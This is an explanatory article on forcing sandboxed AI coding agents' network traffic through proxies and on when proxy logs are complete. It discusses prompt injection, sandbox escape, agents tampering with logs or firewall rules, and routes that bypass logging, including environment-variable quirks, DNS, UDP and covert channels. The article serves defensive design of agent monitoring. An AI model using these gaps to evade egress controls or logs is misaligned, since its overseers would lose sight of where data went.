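# Explicit proxy settings and enforced transparent interception for sandboxed AI agents

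## Sandboxed agents, proxies, and two distinctions between designs

A coding agent is software in which a language model works on a code repository. The model reads files, proposes edits, runs shell commands and reads their output before it chooses the next step. These are ordinary commands, such as those that install a package or run the tests, and they have the same permissions as the user's account. Many operators therefore run them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the commands can access and which machines they can contact. The operating system or the network enforces the boundary between the sandbox and everything else. Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress.

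The restriction is meant to guard against mistaken commands and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they had come from the user.

Sandboxing also reduces interruptions. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it changes a file or runs most commands, and a user who clicks "approve" often enough may stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It gave no sample size or method, and the figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Fewer prompts also matter for logging. No person has reviewed each command the agent runs inside the sandbox, so nobody can reconstruct what those commands did on the network from what the user remembers approving.

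The simplest sandbox would have no network access, but it would be of little use for most work. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, simedw's account of the set-up at the company V7, lists what an agent has to reach: the model provider's servers (unless the model runs locally), documentation, public repositories, and search. If access is unrestricted, a command that can download a package can also upload a secret to a stranger's server or, on a rented cloud machine, query an internal address that provides temporary credentials for the cloud account. Anthropic adds that file and network restrictions depend on each other, because without network limits a compromised agent could send out the user's login keys, and without file limits it could tamper with files to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

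Operators usually settle this by routing outbound traffic through a forward proxy, a server that makes connections on behalf of client programs and can allow, refuse and log each one. The proxy connects only to the destinations named on its allowlist. In Claude Code, the proxy runs outside the sandbox, checks each requested domain and asks the user about new ones.

A firewall alone could also restrict destinations, but simedw considers it too coarse. It allows or drops packets by address and port, so a rule that allows traffic to a model provider allows every operation there, under any credential. V7's proxy reads the requests themselves, applies separate rules to each run, and counts model usage for billing. It also holds the real access keys, so the sandbox contains only placeholders.

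Neither device stops every leak. Anthropic wrote that with sandboxing even a successful prompt injection "is fully isolated", which is too strong if the allowlist contains any site that accepts uploads. simedw concedes in a footnote that data can still leave through permitted destinations. An operator worried about such leaks can check what the agent contacted in the proxy log, which records the connections or requests the proxy received. The log can only cover traffic that reached the proxy, so its value depends on how traffic gets there and whether any can bypass it.

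Researchers have written little about network egress control for AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorts 39 papers on the execution layer of agents into 17 categories and places only one under network egress control. Most of the usable evidence comes from Internet standards, tool documentation and engineers' accounts of what they built.

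### The parts of a network request

A process is a running instance of a program, and it can start other processes. An agent's shell command often starts dozens. For example, a package installer may launch a compiler, a script and a download tool, each as a separate process.

An environment variable is a named piece of text that a process receives when it starts and normally passes on to the processes it starts. By convention, `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` hold the address of a proxy. Each program's developer decides whether the program reads them.

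A numeric IP address identifies a machine on the Internet, and a port number identifies one service on that machine. A TCP connection is a two-way stream of bytes between two such endpoints, and the machines set it up with a short exchange before sending any data. Web servers conventionally listen on port 80 for HTTP, the protocol of the web, and on port 443 for HTTPS, its encrypted form. UDP is a lighter alternative to TCP that sends single packets without first setting up a connection. Most hostname lookups use UDP, and so does the newest version of HTTP.

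A Domain Name System (DNS) lookup turns a hostname such as `registry.npmjs.org` into an IP address. The lookup is itself network traffic, and it usually happens before the connection that needs the address.

TLS is the encryption layer that makes HTTP into HTTPS. The server proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority the client trusts, and the two sides then encrypt everything they exchange. Someone watching the connection from outside can see the server's address and usually its name, but not which page the client requested or what it sent.

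### One HTTPS request through a forward proxy

Suppose an agent runs a command to install the JavaScript package `react`. The installer needs a file from `registry.npmjs.org`, and it has read the proxy's address from `HTTPS_PROXY`. It opens a TCP connection to the proxy, not to the registry, and sends a short request in the clear:

```
CONNECT registry.npmjs.org:443 HTTP/1.1
```

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current core specification of HTTP, defines CONNECT as a request for a tunnel to the named host and port. The proxy can use the host and port to decide whether to allow the connection, and it may have other information too. At V7, each agent run gets a proxy address containing a short-lived token. The client sends this token with every CONNECT request, and the proxy checks it to determine which customer the agent belongs to and what that run may do.

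If the rules forbid the destination, the proxy returns an error. Otherwise, it looks up the hostname, opens a second TCP connection to the registry and reports success to the installer. It then copies bytes in both directions. The installer negotiates TLS with the registry through this tunnel before requesting the file, so the request for `/react` is encrypted when it passes through the proxy.

A proxy that leaves the tunnel sealed can log the time, the hostname, the port, its own verdict and the amount of data. It cannot log the path, because it never sees one. Operators who want more let the proxy end the encryption itself. It makes a certificate for `registry.npmjs.org` on the spot and signs it with its own authority, which the operator has told programs in the sandbox to trust. It can then decrypt the request, read it, and send it on over a second encrypted connection. Coder's *httpjail*,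 an experimental tool that runs a single command behind such a proxy, works this way, and its documentation gives this sample from the request log:

```
2025-09-22T14:23:45.123Z + GET https://registry.npmjs.org/react
```

The line begins with the date and the time to the millisecond, followed by `Z` for universal time. The plus sign means that the rules allowed the request. `GET` is the HTTP method, the type of operation requested, and is used here to fetch a file. The rest is the URL, made up of the scheme (`https`), the hostname and the file's path. Another line in the sample, 222 milliseconds later, has a minus sign, the method `POST` (which sends data) and an address at `analytics.example.com`. The minus sign means that the rules blocked the request. The client received an error, but the log still recorded the attempt.

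This format has no field for the process that made the request, the IP address behind the hostname, or the size or status of the reply. A plus sign therefore doesn't show that the download succeeded. A connection that bypasses the proxy produces no line, so an investigator can't tell from the log alone whether one was made.

### Explicit and transparent

With explicit proxying, the client has the proxy's address and sends its requests there, as the installer did in this example. With transparent interception, the client addresses its requests to the real destination, and the network delivers the connection to the proxy.

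The distinction is older than the web proxies that agents use. The RFC *Classical versus Transparent IP Proxies* (Chatel, 1996) explains it by following the same file transfer directly, through a "classical" proxy (now called explicit) and through a transparent one.

In the classical case, the user tells the transfer program to connect to the proxy. The program needs to look up only the proxy's name and needs a route only to the proxy. The proxy then has to learn the real destination, which Chatel considered the main weakness of the design because every protocol needs its own way to pass the name along. File transfer users typed it at the login prompt in the form `user@target-machine`. For HTTPS, client software can send the destination automatically in a CONNECT request.

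In the transparent case, the user names the real server and the program behaves as though no proxy existed. It looks up the server's address and sends its first packet there. The route passes through the proxy machine, whose modified network software accepts the packet even though it is addressed to another machine. The proxy reads the intended destination from the packet, but this gives it an IP address rather than the hostname that a classical proxy receives.

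Later definitions agree with Chatel's. Fielding writes that an interception proxy differs from an ordinary HTTP proxy in that the client does not choose it. O'Reilly's *Interception Proxying and Caching* describes clients that connect directly to the origin server while a router or switch picks out the web traffic and redirects it. This avoided the work of reconfiguring thousands of browsers, which an Internet provider could not do for its customers anyway. The documentation of mitmproxy, an open-source intercepting proxy that V7 also uses, recommends transparent mode when the operator cannot change the client's behavior, such as with Android apps written without proxies in mind. A coding agent's sandbox presents a similar difficulty because it will run programs that nobody has chosen in advance.

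"Client" here means the program that opens the connection. The user may be unaware of an explicit proxy, and Chatel already knew of software that negotiated with a proxy while giving users the illusion of a direct session. Similarly, an agent's language model may issue an install command with no information about proxies, but the proxying is still explicit if the installer reads the variable and uses the proxy it specifies.

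Product descriptions use "transparent" more loosely. Anthropic writes that a proxy in the web version of Claude Code "transparently handles all git interactions". But the git client in that sandbox authenticates to the proxy with a dedicated credential, so "transparently" seems to mean that the user doesn't have to do anything.

### Advisory and enforced

Whether a client can bypass a proxy is a separate question from whether it knows about the proxy. An arrangement is advisory if it works only when the client cooperates, and enforced if it works whatever the client does, because no other route exists or all other routes are blocked.

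V7's set-up shows that this is independent of the explicit design. simedw began by setting only the proxy variables, on an open network. Common tools and the model providers' own libraries used them, but a program that ignored them could connect directly to the Internet. simedw then tried an isolated container network, which still left hostname lookups as a way out. The final version uses firewall rules that let each sandbox send packets only to the proxy's address and port.

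The variables stayed in the container throughout. They help libraries and package managers find the proxy, and simedw writes that "They play no role in security." The advisory and enforced versions can use identical client software, variables and CONNECT requests. They differ in what happens to a program that ignores the variables. Coder's *landjail Jail Type* documents another way to impose the same kind of restriction, using a Linux kernel feature that stops a program from connecting to any port except the proxy's.

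Chatel's comparison suggests that a classical proxy is the stricter design, at least for the networks he had in mind, although people tend to assume that transparent interception is stricter because the client has no say in it. The packet filters around a classical proxy are simple, because all legitimate traffic begins or ends at the proxy, and the protected network needs no routes to the outside. If the proxy breaks down or someone bypasses it, the filters still tend to block direct traffic. With a transparent proxy, clients must be able to address and route to the whole outside world, so the filters on their side have to let those addresses through. Chatel expected "immediate, total, and undetected accessibility" of the internal network from outside if such a proxy failed and began to forward packets like a plain router.

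He was thinking of company networks and attackers trying to get in, whereas the concern with agents is mostly what gets out. His transparent proxy might also be several routers away from the client. A sandbox on a single machine can have its redirection and blocking rules side by side, which should remove much of the penalty he described. But redirection still gives the client a path towards outside addresses, so another rule has to make sure that the path ends at the proxy.

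Transparent interception can also be advisory. For example, a firewall might redirect TCP connections on ports 80 and 443 to the proxy and leave all other traffic alone. Programs cannot avoid the redirection on those two ports, but a program that uses a different port, or UDP, bypasses the proxy, perhaps unintentionally. The arrangement therefore depends on clients cooperating, even if unknowingly, by following the usual conventions of web software.

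Together the two distinctions give four combinations. The last column describes a program that has never heard of proxy variables.

| Combination | Set-up | What happens to a program that ignores the proxy variables |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, advisory | The sandbox sets `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`; the network stays open | It reaches its destination directly, and the proxy log has no line for it |
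| Explicit, enforced | The sandbox sets the same variables; a firewall accepts packets only to the proxy's address and port | It fails to connect, and the proxy log has no line for it |
| Transparent, advisory | A firewall redirects TCP ports 80 and 443 to the proxy and lets everything else pass | Its web connections on those ports reach the proxy; anything on another port or over UDP leaves without a line |
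| Transparent, enforced | A firewall applies the same redirection and drops everything else | Its web connections on those ports reach the proxy; anything else fails |

In the explicit, enforced row, a program that ignores the variables is blocked, as intended, but its attempt is missing from the proxy log, just as a successful escape would be in the row above. The attempt may be recorded elsewhere. For example, V7's firewall records discarded packets in a separate drop log. In the transparent designs, an ordinary web request from the same program reaches the proxy, which allows or refuses it, and the request usually works.

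### httpjail's weak and strong modes

httpjail contains both sides of the advisory and enforced distinction in one program. Coder, the company that publishes it, calls the two settings weak and strong. In weak mode the tool starts a proxy, sets the variables and runs the command. In strong mode, the default on Linux, it first creates a network namespace, a Linux kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own interfaces, routes and firewall rules. It then redirects web traffic from that namespace to the proxy. Simon Willison, a software developer who described the tool in September 2025, notes that the Linux firewall rules also explicitly deny additional network access, which puts strong mode in the last row of the table.

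Strong mode needs administrator rights and exists only on Linux. On macOS, the system's packet filter cannot select connections for redirection by the user or group that made them, so httpjail cannot divert one command's traffic without affecting the rest of the computer. It therefore always runs in weak mode there. In Coder's own comparison of platforms, the macOS entry for whether the tool can force all traffic through the proxy is "Apps must cooperate". The opening description of httpjail, as a transparent proxy that intercepts all HTTP and HTTPS traffic from a process and its children, is accurate only for strong mode.

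Switching httpjail from weak to strong mode replaces an explicit, advisory proxy with a transparent, enforced one. These are two separate changes, though a reader who knows only these modes could easily conclude that explicit proxies are weak and transparent ones strong. Two other httpjail features show that the distinctions are separate. In server mode, httpjail runs as a standalone proxy and isolates nothing, so programs have to be configured to use it, and Coder recommends adding firewall rules that force web traffic through the proxy. Another option, which Willison mentions, locks down a Docker container so that it can reach only the httpjail proxy on the network, then starts it.

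Even strong mode may not be purely transparent. Coder's configuration page lists `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` among the variables that httpjail sets automatically in the confined process, with no exception for Linux. If httpjail does set them on Linux, a program that reads the variables connects to the proxy explicitly, while a program that ignores them reaches it through redirection.

The request log has the same documented format on macOS and Linux. Running the same command on each may produce logs that look alike, but only the Linux log will include web requests from programs that ignored the proxy variables.

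## What it means for a proxy log to be complete by construction

After an agent's run, an operator may want to know which machines the agent contacted and which it didn't. The operator can use a proxy log to rule out contact with a machine only if every connection that left the sandbox would have produced a log entry.

Let p be a program that the sandbox might run, together with its inputs and every process it starts. A flow is one exchange between p and a machine outside the sandbox, such as a TCP connection or a series of UDP packets between the same two endpoints. E(p) is the set of flows that leave the sandbox, and R(p) is the set of flows that the proxy records.

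```
Complete for p:             E(p) ⊆ R(p)
Complete by construction:   E(p) ⊆ R(p) for every p the sandbox can run
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The sets need not be equal, because R(p) also contains requests that the proxy refused. The proxy counts as part of the boundary, so a refused request reaches the proxy but doesn't leave. The TCP connection on each side of the proxy is part of the same flow, and one record covers both connections even if they carry fifty encrypted web requests.

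A proxy log is incomplete only when a flow leaves the sandbox without a record. A flow that a firewall blocks before it reaches the proxy neither leaves the sandbox nor appears in the log, so it doesn't affect completeness. A sandbox with no network access therefore has an empty log that is complete by construction.

The "for every p" in the definition has to be justified by how the system is built, because nobody can list an agent's programs in advance and test them all. An operator might run twenty test programs, capture their traffic separately and find a log record for every flow, but the twenty-first program could still take a route that the others never used. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the same difficulty with "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into computer systems to test them. A successful break-in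 revealed a flaw, but a failed attempt gave no grounds for calling the system secure.

### Accuracy, attribution, content and attempts

A complete log can still contain false records. A line might name one host when the connection went to another, and it would still satisfy the formula above, which only requires that a record exists. *Towards a Secure and Efficient System for End-to-End Provenance* (McDaniel, Butler and colleagues, 2010) treats completeness and accuracy as separate guarantees for provenance, the recorded history of a piece of data, including the programs that handled it.

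A complete log also doesn't necessarily show who was responsible. httpjail's log lines don't identify a process, and V7's token identifies only the agent run, though that is often enough.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists fields that an audit record should hold, including the task behind a call, the authorization in force, the inputs and outputs, and the policy decision. These fields help an investigator interpret a record, but a log that includes them in every record could still omit the connection the investigator is looking for.

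Completeness is most easily confused with completeness over attempts, which requires T(p) ⊆ R(p), where T(p) is the set of flows that p tries to open, whether or not they get out. This condition is stronger because T(p) contains all of E(p) and usually more. An operator needs only the weaker condition to establish where data could have gone, but noticing that a newly installed package tried to contact an unknown server requires the stronger one or a second source, such as a firewall's drop log.

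### Reference monitors and provenance monitors

The idea of a check that covers programs nobody has seen comes from access control. Anderson's panel was concerned with computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might write a hostile program. It proposed building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

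- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that a program can alter is worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and need the same protection and scrutiny.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two.

Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) applies the second requirement to every program, including the operating system, and existing machines failed to meet it. On Honeywell's HIS 635, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. Treating the operating system as the checking mechanism would make the machine fail the third requirement instead,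 because the operating system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis.

Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, stated the second requirement as a general design principle called complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The principle covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. A sandbox has all of these phases, including the time before its firewall rules load and the time when its proxy restarts.

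They were less hopeful about the suggestion that a system could reliably record each compromise instead of using more elaborate machinery to prevent it. They compared this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, where a thief can get at the papers but the damage to the cabinet will reveal the theft. They wrote that computers seldom used the approach because a break-in usually does no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage, including any record of the tampering stored in the system. The same objection applies to a proxy log if a program in the sandbox can edit it.

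Later researchers applied the reference monitor to record-keeping. McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term "provenance monitor" for an instrument that collects provenance on a computer. *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates, Tian and colleagues, 2015) presents one called Linux Provenance Modules, whose goals come from Anderson's requirements. The requirement that the monitor be "always invoked" became the goal of a record that is "gapless in its description of system activity".

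Bates and colleagues built their system into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program has to call to open a file or use the network. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel first runs its ordinary permission checks. It then reaches an authorization hook, a point in the code where a security module grants or denies the request. Bates and colleagues added more than 170 provenance hooks, one directly after each authorization hook. Each provenance hook tries to record the operation, and the kernel proceeds only if the recording succeeds.

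Earlier researchers had verified that an authorization hook precedes every security-sensitive operation. The system built by Bates and colleagues places a provenance hook after each authorization hook, so every such operation also passes a provenance hook, whichever program requested it. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally verify their system independently, so its guarantee depends on the earlier results. CamFlow, another system for recording provenance on Linux, also bases its completeness on the operating system's reference monitor.

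Two consequences of this design also apply to proxies. First, the provenance hook runs after authorization, so the system cannot record failed access attempts. Bates and colleagues leave those to the security module's own log, which corresponds to a firewall's drop log. Second, if an attacker exhausts the resources needed for recording, the kernel refuses every operation and the computer stops working. They accept this because the record remains accurate, but an operator whose agents do paid work may be less willing to accept the outage.

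### The four premises

For a proxy log, the corresponding argument has four premises:

1. The boundary encloses every process whose traffic matters.
2. The only way out of the boundary ends at the proxy.
3. The proxy records each connection, and forwards nothing it cannot record.
4. The sandbox cannot change the rules, the proxy or the log.

The four premises together imply that every flow that matters has a record if it leaves the boundary. The process that sends the flow is inside the boundary (premise 1), so the flow has to cross the boundary to reach another machine. The only crossing ends at the proxy (premise 2), which either writes a record or sends nothing on (premise 3). Premise 4 ensures that the other three stay true while the program runs and that the record is still there afterwards.

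The conclusion holds for every program p because the argument does not depend on any facts about p, such as whether it reads proxy variables, which protocol it uses or what its author intended.

The argument also doesn't depend on whether the client knows about the proxy, so explicit and transparent designs can both satisfy the premises. An advisory design cannot, because it leaves a way out that bypasses the proxy, which violates premise 2. An enforced design can still have an incomplete log, for example if its proxy forwards some connections without recording them.

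Premise 1, unlike the other three, determines which programs the formula covers. If a process that matters runs outside the boundary, its flows are not in E(p), so the log misses them even though the formula remains true. The same happens if commands run before the boundary is in place.

Without premise 2, even a program that isn't hostile can send traffic by a route that bypasses the proxy. The usual mistake is to block only the routes that someone has thought of. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is to start from no access and list what to permit. If the operator forgets to list a permission, something legitimate stops working and a user complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition lets traffic out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

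Routes are also easy to miscount. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a checkpoint in an operating system kernel for calls that agents make to tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for such calls. The first version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths in the system passed a check. The author then built a new test program to list the paths, found 59, of which 43 had checks, and withdrew the claim. The revised claim covers only the tool calls and the functions the system offers to agents. It excludes ordinary system calls, where six paths still had no check. The checkpoint's counters could not have revealed the gap because they count only the calls that pass through it.

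Premise 3 fails if the proxy keeps forwarding traffic when its disk is full or its logging component has crashed, or if it forwards a protocol it has no log format for. A proxy that writes its log line only when a connection closes may also lose the line if it crashes mid-connection, after data has already left. The safe order is to write the record before performing the operation, as Bates and colleagues did.

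Premise 4 is necessary because "every p" includes programs that try to rewrite the firewall rules, stop the proxy or delete lines from the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write a simple log file that a malicious tool or "skill" (an add-on package for an agent) can overwrite. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has called for logging that resists tampering by agent systems. A proxy outside the sandbox can write its log to a place that no process inside can reach.

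Digital signatures can't replace this argument, because they show only that nobody has altered a record since the proxy signed it, and a flow that never reached the proxy has no record to sign. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates the test for tampering from the test for completeness. An auditor uses signatures and a checkpoint held by another party to detect tampering. To support the claim that every external action is logged, the auditor has to match the log in both directions with an independent record that the agent does not write and "that every relevant action must reach". That last condition is premise 2 applied to the second record. If a flow avoids both records, they will still match even though both are incomplete.

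### What the operator still has to trust

The conclusion is only as reliable as the components that make the premises true. GitHub's *Security Architecture* for its Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents on GitHub's own virtual machines, lists these components as the hardware, the kernel, the container runtime (the software that starts and isolates containers) and three privileged containers, one of which sets up the firewall. The design also relies on the configuration files and the tools that interpret them. Assuming all of these can be trusted, GitHub claims that its isolation holds even if an attacker fully controls an untrusted component and runs arbitrary code in it, so the claim covers every p.

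An operator has to read such descriptions closely. One passage in the same document describes redirecting HTTP and HTTPS traffic to a proxy, which alone would not establish premise 2 for other traffic. Another passage states that the agent's container can reach the outside only through the proxy, as premise 2 requires. The setup process addresses premise 4 by dropping its permission to change firewall rules before it starts the agent.

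Trusted components do fail. Rashidi confirmed a now-patched flaw in runc, a container runtime underneath many agent sandboxes, that let a specially made container escape to the host's file system. Until such a flaw is patched, a program can get outside the boundary, and the premises no longer hold. Configuration is also a weak point, because every enforcement mechanism in Rashidi's survey assumes an honest policy author and none deals with mistakes in the policy.

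Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small, isn't one of the four premises, but it affects how confident anyone can be that the premises hold. A firewall with a few rules and one exit is easy to inspect. A proxy that decrypts traffic, applies a policy to each request and holds access keys produces richer records, but it has much more code to verify, and an exploitable bug in any of it could undermine premises 3 and 4.

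Some leaks fall outside the definition. GitHub excludes covert channels, in which a program signals through something not meant to carry messages, such as the timing of permitted requests. The log may record every one of those requests correctly without showing the message. In a more ordinary case, an allowed host passes data on to a third machine. The log records only the flow to the allowed host, because that is the only flow that left the boundary.

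### Eight connection attempts

The table below compares the designs on the same set of cases. Attempts A to G come from programs inside one sandbox. Attempt H comes from a tool server that the user started outside the sandbox. A tool server is a separate program that the agent calls to perform a task.

| Attempt | Program | Destination | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `curl`, a command-line download tool | A host on the allowlist | HTTPS, TCP port 443 |
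| B | `npm`, the JavaScript package installer | A host on the allowlist | HTTPS, TCP port 443 |
| C | `curl` | A host not on the allowlist | HTTPS, TCP port 443 |
| D | A script that ignores the proxy variables and opens its own TLS connection | A host on the allowlist | TLS, TCP port 443 |
| E | A database driver, the library a program uses to talk to a database | A database server outside the sandbox | The database's own protocol, TCP port 5432 |
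| F | A client that uses HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP | A web server outside the sandbox | HTTP/3, UDP port 443 |
| G | A program that sends its own DNS query | A resolver (a server that answers DNS queries) outside the sandbox | DNS, UDP port 53 |
| H | A tool server outside the sandbox | A host on the Internet | HTTPS, TCP port 443 |

D, E and F already have the IP address they need. If they had to look it up, a design that blocked DNS lookups would appear to stop all three, and the comparison wouldn't test how the design handles the connections themselves.

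Like A, D goes to a permitted host on the usual port, but the program opens the connection differently. E uses TCP for a non-web protocol, and F is web traffic that doesn't use TCP. C is the only attempt that the allowlist clearly forbids, so it shows whether a design records refusals.

G is a flow under the definition, even if no connection follows it, because the program can choose the name in the query and that name reaches a machine outside the sandbox.

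The questions for each attempt are whether the flow leaves and whether the proxy log has a record of it. If the proxy log has none, it also matters whether a drop log or another source does. H needs a separate answer because it never starts inside the boundary that the formula describes.

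## Proxy environment variables and what they leave to the client

An operator who relies on proxy variables sets a few lines of text before the agent starts, such as these:

```
http_proxy=http://proxy:8080
https_proxy=http://proxy:8080
all_proxy=http://proxy:8080
no_proxy=localhost,127.0.0.1,.company.com
```

The first two names begin with the scheme of the address the client wants to fetch, so `https_proxy` covers requests for `https://` addresses even though the client here connects to the proxy itself over plain HTTP. `all_proxy` is a fallback for schemes that have no variable of their own, and `no_proxy` lists hosts that clients should contact directly. Many programs accept the same names in capitals.

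curl's *Proxy environment variables* describes how one client uses them. Given an address that begins with `https`, curl looks for `https_proxy`. If that variable is missing, it tries `ALL_PROXY`. It also compares the hostname with the exclusion list. If curl finds no proxy, or the host is on the list, it connects straight to the destination. It reports no error, because a direct connection is what most users want most of the time.

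Processes pass these variables to the processes they start, so a value set once in the agent's shell reaches the package installer, the compiler that the installer starts, and any process started after that in the chain. Each process can edit or delete its own copy, and the processes it starts afterwards inherit the change. The proxy cannot detect these changes.

No standard defines the proxy variables. The code-hosting company GitLab (2021) compared several clients after a customer's services stopped communicating. It traced the convention to libwww, the library that most web clients used in 1994. Libwww read only lower-case variable names, and its exclusion list contained hosts with optional ports. Developers who later wrote their own HTTP code copied the idea with variations. The first versions of wget, a download tool from 1996, also used only lower-case names, and curl added upper-case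 names in 1998. GitLab drafted a list of common rules, but current clients still differ.

### How common clients treat the variables

The table below draws on curl's documentation, Requests' *Advanced Usage*, Go's source code (2017), Node.js's guide to enterprise networks, OpenJDK's *Networking Properties* and Gradle's *Accessing the web through a proxy*. Requests is a Python library for web requests, Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, OpenJDK is the main open-source version of Java, and Gradle is a build tool that runs on Java. SSH is an encrypted protocol for remote logins that Git can also use to transfer code.

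| Client | Does it read the variables? | Upper or lower case | `ALL_PROXY` |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | Yes | Either, lower case first, but `http_proxy` in lower case only | Yes |
| Python requests | Yes, unless the program passes its own proxy with the request | Either, lower case first | Yes |
| Go | Yes, for HTTP and HTTPS | Either, upper case first | No |
| Node.js | Only after an opt-in switch | Either, lower case first | Not in its guide |
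| Java | No, it has its own settings | Not applicable | No, but it has a general SOCKS setting |
| Gradle | No, it uses Java's settings | Not applicable | No |
| Git over HTTPS | Yes, through curl's library, unless Git's own `http.proxy` setting overrides them | As for curl | Yes |
| SSH, and Git over SSH | No, the user has to configure SSH separately | Not applicable | No |

Node.js is probably the most important of these for coding agents, because so much of what they install and run is JavaScript. Its built-in request functions use the variables only if `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY` is set to 1 or the program starts with `--use-env-proxy`. Support begins with versions 22.21.0 and 24.5.0 (24.0.0 for `fetch`). Older versions still connect directly when `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY` is set. npm also runs on Node.js but has its own proxy support, so it reads the variables without either setting. A package's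 installation scripts don't inherit that support.

A single install command can therefore send some traffic through the proxy and some directly. The download library for Electron, a desktop application framework, uses the proxy variables automatically only if another variable, `ELECTRON_GET_USE_PROXY`, is true. Without that setting, npm may fetch the Electron package through the proxy, and the library then downloads the much larger program files directly.

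Java takes its proxy from properties such as `https.proxyHost`, which have no default value. It can also use the proxy settings of Windows, macOS or the Gnome desktop, but that option is off by default. In INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, a developer's account of a sandbox on a Mac, curl and the coding agents Codex and Claude Code used the usual proxy variables, while Gradle, which runs on Java, needed its own file with the proxy's address and port set separately for HTTP and HTTPS.

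That file also contains a line for `https.nonProxyHosts`, a list of hosts that HTTPS requests should contact directly. According to OpenJDK, HTTPS uses the HTTP list, so the extra line should have no effect. This does no harm here because both lists are the same, but if a developer put different hosts in them, the resulting policy would differ from the one in the file. Gradle's example includes a comment that the odd-looking name is not a typo. Gradle's page also still shows a username setting for SOCKS proxies that, according to OpenJDK's *Clean up networking properties documentation*, Java no longer uses.

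If Go cannot parse the proxy's address, it treats the proxy as unset and connects directly. A typo in the variable can therefore make Go programs bypass the proxy instead of failing. Go also sends HTTPS requests directly if the operator sets only `HTTP_PROXY`, because it does not fall back to that variable when `HTTPS_PROXY` is unset.

### httpoxy and the capital letters

curl's exception for `http_proxy` comes from a clash of names. The Common Gateway Interface (CGI) is an old method by which a web server runs a script to answer a request. The server passes each header of the request to the script as an environment variable whose name begins with `HTTP_`. A visitor who sends a header called `Proxy` can therefore create a variable called `HTTP_PROXY` and choose its value. If the script then makes a web request of its own, using a client that trusts the variable, that request goes through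 a machine of the visitor's choosing.

Scheirlinck and colleagues (2016), in *httpoxy*, publicized the flaw after an engineer at Vend found a live case. They confirmed it in software written in PHP, Python and Go. Requests for `https://` addresses were safe, because clients read the proxy for those requests from an environment variable that no request header can set. Ullrich (2016), in *HTTP Proxy Header Vulnerability ("httpoxy")*, judged that the vast majority of web applications were unaffected.

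The flaw was discovered, and curl had fixed it, years before the 2016 disclosure. Scheirlinck and colleagues date its discovery in a Perl library to March 2001 and curl's fix to the following month, while GitLab says curl stopped reading the uppercase `HTTP_PROXY` in March 2009. After the disclosure, Go and Python instead began checking for `REQUEST_METHOD`, a variable that CGI requires the server to set. If it is present, Python ignores `HTTP_PROXY`, and Go returns an error for plain HTTP requests that would have used the proxy.

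Few of an agent's commands run under CGI, but curl applies its lowercase-only rule for `http_proxy` everywhere except on systems where variable names are case-insensitive. INNOQ's settings use only capitals and omit `ALL_PROXY`, so on their own they would make curl send an `https://` request through the proxy and an `http://` request directly. V7's settings are also in capitals but include `ALL_PROXY`, which curl accepts, so both requests reach the proxy. Neither source mentions this difference, and both later add firewall rules that block the direct request. An operator without such rules should set each variable in both upper and lower case, with the same value.

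### What clients exclude under NO_PROXY

Requests to hosts covered by a `NO_PROXY` entry bypass the proxy and its log, and clients differ in which hosts they treat an entry as covering. GitLab's 2021 comparison is still a good guide to the kinds of differences, though some of its details are out of date.

| Entry | curl | Go | Node.js |
|---|---|---|---|
| `company.com` | That host and its subdomains | That host and its subdomains | That host only |
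| `.company.com` | That host and its subdomains | Subdomains only | Subdomains |
| `192.168.0.0/16`, a block of addresses | The block, since version 7.86.0 | The block | Not a documented form; it accepts a range with a first and last address |
| `*` | Every host | Every host | Every host |

Among the clients that GitLab examined, only Go and Ruby accepted blocks of addresses, though curl has since added support. GitLab's 2021 article recommended including a port number in entries, but its *Setting custom environment variables* now tells administrators not to. Java's list separates hosts with vertical bars and uses asterisks as wildcards, so an operator can't copy the comma-separated value into it unchanged.

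If the exclusion list contains `company.com`, a Go program that contacts `files.company.com` connects directly and leaves no line in the log, while a Node.js program with the switch on goes through the proxy and is logged. An investigator who finds no line for that host would need to know which program might have contacted it, but the log format in the earlier example has no field for the program.

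None of the implementations that GitLab examined looks up a hostname to see whether its address is on the list, so excluding an IP address works only when the program itself uses that address. Go also never uses a proxy for `localhost`, the name a machine uses for itself, even if the list doesn't include it. chalstrick (2016), in *Allow usage of proxies even when contacting localhost*, encountered this rule in Git LFS, an extension for storing large files. With mitmproxy running as the proxy on a development machine, chalstrick could see all the traffic between Git and a local server but none from Git LFS, which skipped the proxy because the server was local. That traffic never left the machine, so it wasn't egress, but the captured record looked healthy even though it was missing one of the two clients.

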